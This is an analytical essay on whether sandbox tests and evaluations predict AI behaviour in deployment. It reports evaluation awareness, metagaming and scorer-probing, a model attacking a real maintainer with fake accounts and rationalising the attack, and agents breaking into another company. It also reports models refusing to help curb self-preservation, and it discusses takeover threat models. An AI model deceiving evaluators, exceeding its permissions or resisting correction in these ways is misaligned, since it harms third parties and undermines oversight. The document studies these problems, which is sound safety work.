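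Irrelevant details can also change a model's verdict. Zhang (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, added emotionally charged pictures and stories that had no bearing on the cases to standard moral tests. These additions could shift models' judgements by more than 30%, even where the right answer was clear. People showed similar weaknesses in the experiments on order and wording, so instability alone doesn't show that models lack human concepts, but it is more worrying in clear cases than in finely balanced dilemmas.

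Average agreement with people can hide other differences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models' preferences about whom a self-driving car should spare are close to people's overall, but that the models apply them almost without exception where people are divided. The models' answers also vary with the language of the question. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) similarly reports that models do worse on tests of moral reasoning when the language or prompt changes, and takes this as a sign that they match the form of good answers without reasoning from principles.

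*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared the reasons that people and models gave for their verdicts on real dilemmas. Ten values made up 81.6% of the values that models mentioned, but only 35.2% of those that people mentioned. A model that relies so heavily on a few values could often reach the usual verdict and still overlook the consideration that decides an unusual case.

### Armstrong's plucked chicken

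Armstrong informally tested for this sort of oversight. According to an old story, Plato defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes answered by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong described the scene to Claude Fable 5 without mentioning a bird. In his version, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs one of his "fellows" by the neck and says this one isn't a real human, being small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener replies that excluding him would be wrong.

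Claude agreed with the second listener, because small, pale or slow people are still people. It recognised the likeness to the story about Plato and said the first listener should have found a plucked bird instead of grabbing his neighbour, but it did not ask whether the small, pale fellow was a bird.

Armstrong takes this as support for his view that models seldom notice a misleading description, but the trial shows very little by itself. He reports one prompt and one reply, with no human readers for comparison, and he admits that the wording was misleading, since "fellow" usually means a human. Many people would probably have read it as the model did. A critic pointed out that Diogenes' audience could see the chicken, whereas the model was given only a few words.

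Claude's values don't seem to have been at fault either. When someone calls a being a "stupid little fellow", it is safer to assume the being is a person than to assume it is poultry. If Claude failed, it was in understanding the situation. To find out whether models are worse at this than people, researchers would need to test both on many misleading descriptions, and include honest ones to detect models that are suspicious of everything.

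### Whether the gaps close with scale

Armstrong thinks engineers are patching such gaps one at a time. Once they turn a failure into a benchmark, they can usually train a model to pass it, but a new failure appears somewhere else. He compares this to self-driving cars, which still need human oversight because they can't cope consistently with novel situations. His opponents reply that models keep getting better at skills such as describing a scene, and will eventually be good enough. One of them grants that models generalise less well than people but thinks critics exaggerate the difference. Armstrong concedes that each side can read the same evidence as strong confirmation of its own view.

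Larger models have come closer to people's average moral verdicts, which is some evidence that models understand values better as they scale. Their motivation to act on those values has not shown a comparable improvement. Emergent misalignment was more common in the more capable models, and Evans told Qureshi that stronger models are also better at acting on bad motives. He described a model from an Anthropic experiment that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then tried to sabotage safety research in a real codebase.

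Anthropic's results offer some support to both sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on imitations of the blackmail test and almost never failed it. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to benefit from the newer methods. Sonnet 4.5's success on the blackmail test is a patch of the kind Armstrong describes, while the comparison with Opus 4.5 suggests that better training can do more than patch. Anthropic later looked for misbehaviour in other simulated jobs and found agents altering records, hiding a change to code, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human who was acting for them.

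Jagadeesh and colleagues found only a weak tendency for OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 that did well on one evaluation of conduct to do well on others. The average rank correlation between evaluations was 0.107, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the models and 0 unrelated ones. This is low, though higher than chance would produce. A general disposition toward good conduct may exist, but a model's score on one evaluation seems to depend mostly on factors specific to that evaluation. It is therefore risky to infer from a model's good conduct in familiar situations that it will behave well in new kinds of situations.

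### Results that would change minds

A better test of comprehension would use cases written by people outside the company after the model's training ended. Other people would judge the cases independently, without seeing the model's answers, and the researchers would grade the model only on cases where those judges largely agreed. Some descriptions would leave out the important feature or give it a misleading name. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) has some of these elements. It had people compare answers from six models with those of 22 non-philosophers, and examined whether the results depend on whether the morally relevant features are pointed out in the scenario.

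Researchers would then repeat the test with new cases every few months. If, without further training, a model's verdicts kept matching the judges' about as well as another person's would, Armstrong would have much less reason to think that current designs lack the ability. If each new model passed the old batches but did no better than its predecessor on the latest one, people who rely on scale should begin to doubt that the gaps are closing.

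Researchers need to measure motivation separately. After asking a model what an assistant should do in a situation, they could give it tools and put it in that situation, where doing wrong would give it some advantage. For example, a model might say that nobody may delete a copied patient without permission, and later find that it can finish an urgent job only by deleting the copy to free disk space. If larger models gave better verdicts but deleted the copy about as often as smaller ones, scale would be improving comprehension without solving Carlsmith's problem of disposition. If training on reasons in ordinary cases, with no examples about copies, made deletions rare, that would be much stronger evidence that good motives carry over than the blackmail tests provide.

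## How well a realistic sandbox predicts behaviour in deployment

Tests are most informative when the sandbox closely resembles the work an AI will do and people can judge the results. In these cases, nobody has to extend a value concept to a new kind of being. The open question is whether the AI will behave in deployment as it did in the test, which developers can check after release.

### Replaying real conversations

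Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI with models of the GPT-5 series. They built their sandbox from conversations that people had already had with ChatGPT:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
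3. Have the new, unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add them to the list.
5. Count how often each kind occurs. This rate is the forecast for the new model.
6. After release, count again in real conversations, using the same grading method, and compare.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to deceiving users about tool use. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their forecasts before looking at the real figures, although they had improved the method after the model's release.

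Most forecasts came within two to five times the real rate. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For some kinds of forbidden content, OpenAI also had a more traditional test made of prompts that had caused trouble before. For that content, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the traditional test.

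The simulation was about as accurate overall as simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. It beat this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and for 8 of the 11 whose rates changed substantially. Developers most need to know about the kinds whose rates change substantially, but they don't know in advance which those are.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated software and the real thing. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, which suggests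 that better engineering could fix much of the problem.

Agents that edit files and run programs are harder to simulate, because an unreleased model can't safely be run on live systems. The researchers had another model simulate the tools, with access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and records of how real tools had responded. A model asked to pick the real transcript from each pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have those aids, the figure was only 11.6%.

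### What a replay can contain

A replay of old conversations covers only what users already do. If people ask a chatbot whether they would survive mind uploading, their questions will be in the sample, and developers can read the new model's answers. But the sample can't include an uploaded person asking a hospital about his prescription, because no uploaded people exist. More ordinary changes raise the same problem. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence about a model that suddenly gains new tools or powers, because old conversations give it few chances to use them.

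A sandbox test can also miss rare disasters. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in every 10 million conversations. A replay of 1 million conversations has a chance of 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%, of containing at least one case. Developers would need to replay about 30 million to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A service that handled 100 million conversations a day would average ten such disasters in that time.

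The method also regenerates one reply at a time, so it shows little about how a model and a user influence each other over weeks. It could therefore miss manipulation, which can consist of many replies that are each harmless on their own.

Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. This version predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance, but a regulator would want higher accuracy before relying on it.

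### When a model recognises a test

Replayed conversations have another advantage, which is that models seldom take them for tests. The researchers measured three signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2:

| Sign | Real conversations | Traditional tests | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A separate copy of the model, shown the transcript, calls it a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% | 18–19 |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% | 67–1,489 |
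| The model reasons about how somebody is grading or overseeing it | 0.12% | 61.87–76.03% | 516–634 |

The first row covers all kinds of traditional tests, and the other two cover alignment tests. In the alignment tests, the signs were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common as in real use. In the replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. Many traditional tests were obviously tests, for example because they used exam-style questions.

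The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, express this distortion as

ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is how often a model does something in test-like settings and P_D is how often it does it in settings like real use. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer promises a rate below 10% after release. If recognising tests suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, ED is −0.20 and the real rate is 0.05 + 0.20 = 25%. An average over both settings can't reveal the difference. A model that schemes in every real task and in no test has the same average as one that schemes half the time everywhere.

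Vishwarupe and colleagues cite experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research as evidence that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. The model took more covert actions when the experimenters suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they introduced such reasoning.

A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. If it thinks its victims are imaginary, it may see no reason to spare them. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models may also misbehave because they sense that safety researchers are looking for misbehaviour. Even when told that they were serving real users, the models estimated a 15% to 55% chance that they were being tested, and a higher chance when the prompt imitated an AI researcher's prose. A scheming model that suspected a test should have behaved well, but these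 models still misbehaved. The argument is suggestive at best. Baek and colleagues concede that a clever schemer might distrust cues about whether it is being tested, and their measurements of a model's internal activity couldn't distinguish a wish to please from a wish to deceive.

It is also unclear how to train the problem away. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), OpenAI researchers traced how it arose in the model o3. As o3 learned to solve harder problems, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which it mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. It also reasoned more about graders and overseers in general, which the researchers call metagaming.

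Metagaming occurred alongside both good and bad conduct. In one test, the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between the end of that training and release, metagaming in this test fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model acquired better motives or only stopped writing down its reasoning about graders.

### The UK institute's case study

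The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tried to find out what reveals to a model that it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research, for example while helping to make another model less inclined to preserve itself. A separate model simulated the users and the computer.

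A model might recognise such a test because the simulated computer behaves oddly or because the request is unusual. To separate these causes, the researchers took ordinary coding jobs that their colleagues had given Claude and ran them through the simulator. The Claude models could hardly distinguish the results from the real transcripts, and the best was right 62% of the time. But they could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, because the request, rather than the simulated computer, made them suspicious.

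Suspicion of that kind needn't make a test unreliable. If a real request to weaken a model's self-preservation would make the assistant just as suspicious, its behaviour in the test is still a fair guide to its behaviour in deployment. The test misleads only if the assistant treats the same request differently once it believes the stakes are real.

None of the four models sabotaged anything. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but human reviewers checked a sample of these and found only false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, sometimes on the grounds that a model's self-preservation was worth protecting. The researchers saw the same reluctance in their own work when Sonnet 4.5 declined to format text describing their scenarios. This is only an anecdote, but it is an example of behaviour in a sandbox also occurring outside it.

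The absence of sabotage is weaker evidence. Souly and colleagues point out that a model that sabotages research only when it is sure it won't be noticed would have passed. When they reasoned before acting, Sonnet 4.5 also mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. The researchers couldn't see GPT-5's full reasoning.

### Making simulations harder to recognise

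In September 2026, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, from several groups including AISI and Anthropic, published *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, which describes two ways to make simulations more convincing. They began with tests in which one model, the auditor, invents a situation and plays every role except that of the model under test. In the first method, the auditor drafts several versions of its next move, a copy of the tested model criticises each one, and the auditor uses the version the copy rates most like real use. The second method runs the tested model inside the software that programmers use with it, so its instructions and tools are genuine.

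To measure realism, the researchers showed the tested model one simulated and one real transcript and asked which was more realistic. A perfect simulation would be chosen half the time. The first method raised the simulation's share from 10% to 26% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, from 14% to 23% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2% to 7% with Opus 4.8, and from 1% to 6% with GPT-5.5. On coding tasks, using both methods together did better than using either alone. Despite these gains, the simulations were still chosen far less than half the time.

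The more realistic tests also found different misconduct. In the less realistic tests, when GPT-5.5 saw evidence of wrongdoing and had nobody to consult, it sometimes took drastic action, such as emailing a regulator. In the realistic versions, it raised the matter inside the organisation. Sonnet 4.6 had refused openly harmful requests, but it went along with similar harm when it was part of routine work, often after noting the problem in its own reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often reported doing things it hadn't done in the realistic tests.

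Sonnet 4.6's refusals in blunt tests didn't carry over to harm in an office setting, which is a serious warning for anyone who relies on such tests. But whether the model recognised the test may have little to do with this. The auditor made its stories more realistic partly by making the requests subtler and the emergencies less dramatic, and it strayed from the test's original purpose, most of all with GPT-5.5. The tested model therefore faced a different temptation as well as a test that was harder to recognise.

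### The July incident at the UK institute

In July 2026, AISI gave several models cybersecurity challenges that required retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did then, and the models ran without their normal safeguards against cyber misuse. AISI later found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

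In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried and failed to get malicious code into a stranger's software project, creating fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, the model described the people it was dealing with as simulated "personas".

Mythos 5 might therefore seem to have simply mistaken a stranger for part of the exercise. AISI tested this explanation in a follow-up released in October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the model's own summary of its work just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it about the situation.

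After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But with all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model continued in three of 25 runs.

A false belief therefore can't be the whole explanation. The model's arguments for the belief were also suspicious. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 cited the maintainer's use of AI coding tools, which is common among programmers, and even the year being 2026, which was correct. Honest errors would presumably have sometimes favoured the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewards conclusions that let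 a model finish its task, though they admit that their evidence for that cause is indirect.

Mythos 5 seems to have kept its concept of harm when it moved from the test to the internet, since it applied the concept correctly when asked. The failure was mainly one of motive, and the model's mistake about what was real looks more like an excuse than a cause. Alternatively, its understanding of harm may guide its answers to direct questions but have less influence during a long, difficult task. Either way, a tester who only asked questions would have thought Mythos 5 safer than it was.

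The excuse "He is simulated, so nobody gets hurt" is sound today whenever the person really is simulated. A person whose mind had been uploaded to a computer would also be simulated, but whether attacking him hurt anybody would be disputed. A model that had learned to treat "simulated" as permission to harm would need no motivated reasoning to attack him.

### Whether other models took the services to be real

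Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 similar simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or fewer.

Most of the models questioned in a majority of runs whether websites such as GitHub were real. But all except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that the services were real than that they were simulated, so a general belief that nothing was real can't explain their attacks. GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret because in 89% of runs it stated, correctly, that its tools were returning fabricated results. Its attacks still went beyond what its instructions allowed.

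Low scores in this test have several explanations. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but it mainly cited practical obstacles, so it might have gone further if attacking had been easier. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 more often reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from better detection of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this.

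Bad conduct matters even if the model thought it was in a simulation, because a model that would attack simulated people will sometimes mistake real people for simulated ones. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Earlier the same month, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) lists the break-in among several incidents that exposed weaknesses in testing environments and access controls. Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk, of the research groups METR and Redwood Research, examined it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).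 OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators thought the agents' main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

Breaking into another company's computers is a familiar wrong, so the agents didn't have to extend any concept very far to recognise it. Their apparent interest in the scorer suggests a failure of motive and resembles metagaming carried out in the real world. But they may also have misjudged the situation, since an agent can want to know how a scorer works and still believe that everything within reach is part of the exercise. Only an experiment like AISI's, in which researchers correct that belief and see whether the behaviour changes, could distinguish the two explanations.

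The number of agents in a sandbox may matter as much as their motives. Testing one agent at a time reveals little about what 1,200 will do once they can exchange messages, and replaying single replies from old conversations wouldn't reveal it either. About 500 agents stayed out of the attack, so even copies working on similar tasks under similar conditions can behave differently.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

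The incidents at AISI and Hugging Face became known because tests reached real targets. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the testing worked as intended. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model in October, after internal tests in which it hadn't reliably stayed within what it was permitted to do.

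That description fits all three kinds of failure. The model may have misunderstood how far its permission extended in an unfamiliar task, understood the limit and ignored it, or decided that the limit didn't matter because the setting was fake. AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, don't show which of these happened. OpenAI could reasonably withhold the newer model without knowing, since any of these faults would be dangerous in an agent with access to real systems. But the company has to know which fault it is to fix it, because explaining permissions more clearly won't help a model that already understands them.

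The decision also means that nobody can check the sandbox's predictions against how GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved in public use. Developers can usually make that comparison only for models that tested well enough to be released. They may therefore find out after release that a test missed a problem, but they will seldom find out that a test predicted a problem that wouldn't have occurred.

### Checking the forecasts

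Developers could learn how far to trust these tests by publishing forecasts of each model's behaviour before release, for agents as well as chatbots, and letting outsiders count what happens afterwards. The forecasts would have to be more accurate than simply assuming that a new model will behave like its predecessor, especially when it gains tools the predecessor lacked. If they were more accurate over several generations of models, a good result in a realistic sandbox would deserve considerable trust for the uses it simulated. If they were accurate only when successive models were similar, developers should limit a new model's powers after release until they have seen how it uses them.

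To learn whether models such as Opus 5.5 have better values or are only better at recognising tests, researchers could suppress that recognition, both by making the tests more realistic and by altering the models' internal activity. Anthropic could fairly credit its training if the models still declined to attack, but if the attacks returned, the earlier low scores would have reflected the models' ability to recognise tests.

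AISI's experiment with the edited summary could be repeated routinely whenever a model fails in a sandbox. Researchers would give the model convincing evidence that the people affected are real, ask whether the action would harm them, and let it continue. If the model then stops, it had misjudged what was real. If it says the action is harmful but carries on, it has a bad motive. If it accepts that the people are real but sincerely denies that it is harming them, its concept of harm differs from ours.

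## What tests can show about situations nobody can yet build or judge

Developers can compare a forecast with what happens after release only if they can stage the situation beforehand and people can judge how the AI behaved in it. For some of the situations that matter most, one or both are impossible. Nobody can safely test whether an AI would seize power by giving it a real chance to do so, and people who watched an AI deal with an uploaded mind might disagree about whether it had behaved well. *AI safety seems hard to measure* contrasts AI with cars, where researchers can mostly test a design, try another if the result is bad, and feel fairly safe if it is good.

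### What a clean record proves

Suppose an AI passes all of n independent tests. If its true failure rate in situations like those tested is p, the chance of passing them all is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). That chance drops to 5% when pn is about 3, so a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or 0.03% for 10,000 tests.

This limit holds only for situations drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Some situations will be more common after release than they were in testing. If none is more than W times as common, the failure rate can be at most W times as high as in testing, and the limit becomes 3W/n. With 10,000 tests and W = 100, that is 3%. To get back to 0.03%, the developer would need a million tests.

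If a situation occurs in deployment but never in testing, no value of W is large enough, and the tests alone guarantee nothing about how the AI will behave in it. Suppose such situations make up 1% of deployment. The AI could fail in every one of them, so the best guaranteed limit on its overall failure rate is 1% plus whatever the formula gives for the rest. Running more of the same tests reduces only the amount the formula gives.

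The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Ten thousand rewordings of one story are closer to one test than to 10,000. It assumes that the AI behaves in a test as it would in the same situation outside, which may not hold if the AI recognises that it is being tested. It also assumes that graders recognise failures when they happen. If they miss half of them, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles. If people can't agree on what counts as a failure, the failure rate is undefined.

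*A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier*, a forum proposal for a large simulated world, argues that an AI that does what people want in all of a million very different tests will probably do so outside the simulation as well. Passing all of those tests would put the failure rate inside the simulation below 0.0003%. But the author wants no computers in the simulated world, so the tests would omit every situation that involves one. The author lists this gap as a possible cause of failure, but still expects an obedient AI to stay obedient after release. That may be right, but it depends on what the AI learned, which we can't tell from the number of tests.

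### The first real trial

Yudkowsky and Soares think tests will always miss the most important situation, the one in which AI could kill everyone if it chose to. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another online supplement to their book, argues that developers can run safe tests only before AI has that power. An AI that understands its position would know during those tests that it had no realistic chance of taking over, and would know later when it did. If it behaved badly then, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

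They compare this to making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would abuse real power over a country. The townspeople can beat Bob up or refuse him the job, so his good conduct there shows little about what he would do if he had an army and could intimidate a parliament.

Developers could try to get around this by convincing a weak AI that it has a real chance of taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the developers would then be testing an AI foolish enough to believe them. Being told that you have a weapon is also different from building one and understanding it in detail. Developers could also study an AI's internal workings and try to reproduce the state it would be in if it saw a real opportunity to take over. But this would depend on a theory of how its mind works, which they could test only on weaker AIs. The AI's mind might also change a great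 deal as it became more capable or built successors.

In one thought experiment, aliens offer Earth great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery and threaten to destroy it for failing. Scientists have just discovered Newtonian mechanics, which has passed tests in a thousand areas. Small anomalies, such as one in Mercury's orbit, are the only signs that the theory will fail at the speeds the journey requires. The example shows that a theory can pass a great many tests and still fail badly outside the range of conditions they covered. It doesn't show that theories usually fail when people extend them, and Newton's own theory worked for the Moon landing.

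*A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* similarly complains that the book describes accidents in reactors and spacecraft but not the many reactors and spacecraft that worked. It also argues that our experience of AI so far gives no sign that everything depends on crossing a single threshold. One commenter replies that the important gap is between failures that people can observe and failures that kill the observers. This explains why experience so far might be misleading, but not why an AI's behaviour would change once its failures could kill the observers.

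In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith separates how likely a failure is from whether anyone could learn from it. Someone who drinks deadly poison from a new bottle of water can't learn from the mistake, but people drink bottled water anyway because poison is very unlikely. Carlsmith is also confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him if he had the chance, although the friend has never had it. The lack of a second chance makes failure worse but no more likely. The Moon landing succeeded because engineers had learned enough in safer conditions that were similar in the relevant ways. The main disagreement is over whether any safe conditions are similar enough for AI, especially if the AI is trying to mislead its testers.

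Some conditions are hard to reproduce even when they aren't dangerous. Carlsmith mentions how an AI would behave after somebody has factored RSA-2048, an enormous number whose factors nobody knows. Developers can't fake this event, because the AI could check the factors by multiplying them. Safe tests also become scarcer as AIs improve. A superintelligence that was good enough at manipulation might be dangerous even to talk to.

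Carlsmith would like to avoid part of the problem by making sure no single AI can ever take over the world. People could then survive a failure and learn from it. But they might need other powerful AIs to hold each one back, and safety would then depend on what all of them would do if they cooperated. People couldn't learn that by testing each AI separately. Yudkowsky and Soares add that any scheme in which AIs police one another must also work the first time. One success wouldn't be enough either, because each more capable AI would bring another trial, although Carlsmith thinks the earlier success would be useful evidence.

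### Cannell's simulated worlds

Jacob Cannell proposes simulating situations that can't yet be built in reality, inside a world that the AIs take for the real one. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, AIs grow up in a simulation with virtual bodies and believe that they are human in a broad sense. They know nothing about computers, so they lack the concepts they would need to suspect that their world is simulated. The plan therefore requires AIs raised from scratch, because today's language models have already read about computers.

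Magic takes the place of technology in these worlds. The AIs have a reason to master it because it helps them survive, and designers can use it to fit centuries of invention into a short history. Spells can stand in for nuclear weapons or nanotechnology, and the power to raise the dead can stand in for uploading. In the final test, one AI gains enough magic to control the world and must choose between keeping its power forever, to everyone else's detriment, and giving up its own life to bring the others back and empower them.

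Panels of people would score the winning AI's conduct. The AIs would never see the scores, so they couldn't learn to please the judges. Developers could also copy the losers out of several finished worlds and let them choose which world to return to. This would help when human judges disagree, because it would add the judgment of those who live under the winner's decisions.

An AI that expected a god to reward it after death would have a selfish reason to behave well, so Cannell wants worlds without such beliefs. In the later proposal, a creator announces that there is no afterlife and that he checks on the world only every 500 years or so, to get ideas for his next one.

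Unlike Bob, the winning AI would believe that its power was real. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could fool a superintelligence about whether it is in a simulation. They argue in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* that the real world is detailed enough to explain how the AI came to exist, and that it reacts in ways that are hard to fake, such as a billion trades by intelligent people in response to one superhuman stock trade. But they are criticising a plan to make an AI doubt the real world after release. Cannell's AIs need only believe in the simulation until the test ends, and they have never seen a real stock market. McCluskey, in *Blog post review*, calls a similar argument far-fetched for such AIs, partly because a simulation wouldn't have the computing power to support a mind that could spot the difference.

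The shortage of computing power also limits what the test can show. Cannell estimates that 1,000 graphics processors could run between 100 and 1,000 human-level agents at normal speed, but only if the agents shared most of their skills, concepts and memories. He would save more computing power by simulating only what somebody is looking at, as video games do. McCluskey thinks a small village would be enough to reveal many kinds of psychopathy, but that a larger population is needed to see how an AI treats outsiders. Shared memories make this even harder to test, because an AI's kindness to beings who have most of its own memories is little evidence of how it would treat people.

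A small simulated world might also make the AI less ambitious than it would be in ours. McCluskey worries that in a world that seemed as large as ours, the AI might try to build a planet-sized computer, which the simulation couldn't run. A more realistic world could also help the AI find a way out of the simulation.

A commenter on his review objects more basically that the test is useful only if the inhabitants are intelligent and humanlike, and doubts that anyone can create such beings without first uploading real people. Language models can already play human characters in conversation, so the objection is probably too strong for simple tests. But an AI that is cruel to a character may have correctly judged that nobody is there to be hurt. If the inhabitants are human enough to remove that doubt, the test may wrong them. Cannell suggests archiving the ones that matter morally so that somebody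 can revive them later.

Cannell wants minds in these worlds to be separate from matter, so that nobody inside can build a computer, and he admits that this makes it harder to include something like uploading. Using magic also creates a problem, because the programmers would have to decide whether a resurrected villager is the same person as before. The program could give the new body the old mind or create another mind with the same memories. An AI could learn which of these happens and treat the villager accordingly, but this wouldn't prepare it for a world where nobody has written the answer into the program.

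Cannell's proposal would test designs more than individual AIs. If a design did well, developers would train a new AI of that design in the real world. The tests would give evidence that AIs of that design come to care about the simulated beings they are raised among. Developers would still have to assume that an AI of the same design, raised among humans, would come to care about humans.

Under the later proposal, developers would instead release the AI that passed. It would then discover that its world was fake and that people had deleted the AIs that failed. A commenter asks how a compassionate being would react to this. The author suggests exposing AIs to lies, insults and the killing of other AIs inside the simulation, to see whether they stay obedient. But developers can't test an AI's reaction to the discovery itself without revealing that its world is fake, unless they first release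 it into a fake outer world, which it would later have to leave too.

### Testing how an AI extends values

Instead of staging the final situation, developers could also test how the AI extends its concepts to cases that are unfamiliar to it but that people can still judge. AXRP gives the everyday example of whether a new combination of sausage and bread counts as a hot dog. For a moral case, researchers could remove everything about electric power from a model's training data, then explain to the model how electricity works and ask whether taking power from somebody's cable wrongs them. Most people now think it does. A model that agreed, and gave reasons they would accept, would have extended the concept of theft.

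Test cases should vary in how far they are from the training data. One researcher who trained neural networks to recognise forks distinguishes several ways a fork can be new. If a network has seen forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork falls between the examples it knows. A six-tined fork is outside their range in one respect, and a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is unfamiliar in several. A model might handle stolen electricity, which is new in one respect, and still fail on a case that is new in four.

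The statistical limit on the failure rate is much weaker for such tests. Suppose researchers write 500 cases for each of 20 kinds of unfamiliarity, and the AI handles all 10,000 correctly. The limit is still 0.03% for new cases of those 20 kinds, but it rises to about 3/20, or 15%, for a new kind, because the sample is then only 20 kinds. Even the 15% limit holds only if the new kind comes from the same source as the others.

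Researchers can make large comparisons of how some agents behave in unfamiliar environments. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used rewards to train agents on one or more tasks in turn. They compared more than 100 training sequences and observed the agents' behaviour in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They say researchers still lack a principled understanding of how an agent's training history determines what it will do in new environments. Their approach would be harder to apply to value concepts, because someone would have to judge every environment morally.

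Testing whether an AI notices that a case is unfamiliar and asks about it requires less agreement than testing whether it decides the case correctly, because people who disagree about the right decision can still agree that the AI shouldn't make it alone. A tester might mix 50 such cases with 950 ordinary ones. An AI that always asks would catch all 50 but be useless, so the tester also has to count unnecessary questions. An AI that asked about 48 of the 50 and only 19 of the 950 would be far better.

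Armstrong expects an AI that can generalise values to ask less often as it learns from the answers. An AI that has become overconfident also asks less often, so a drop in questions is harder to interpret. To tell the difference, the tester would need to keep adding new kinds of unfamiliar cases, but she can't include a kind that hasn't occurred to her.

### The regress

An AI that extends values well in every withheld case has shown a skill. To trust that skill in a situation nobody can judge, the tester must assume that it carries over, which is the same problem she started with when she asked whether the AI's verdicts carry over. She could test the assumption by withholding whole groups of cases, such as everything to do with death, but then she would have to assume that success on those groups carries over to others. At every stage, her test cases differ from the cases she is worried about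 in that people can judge them.

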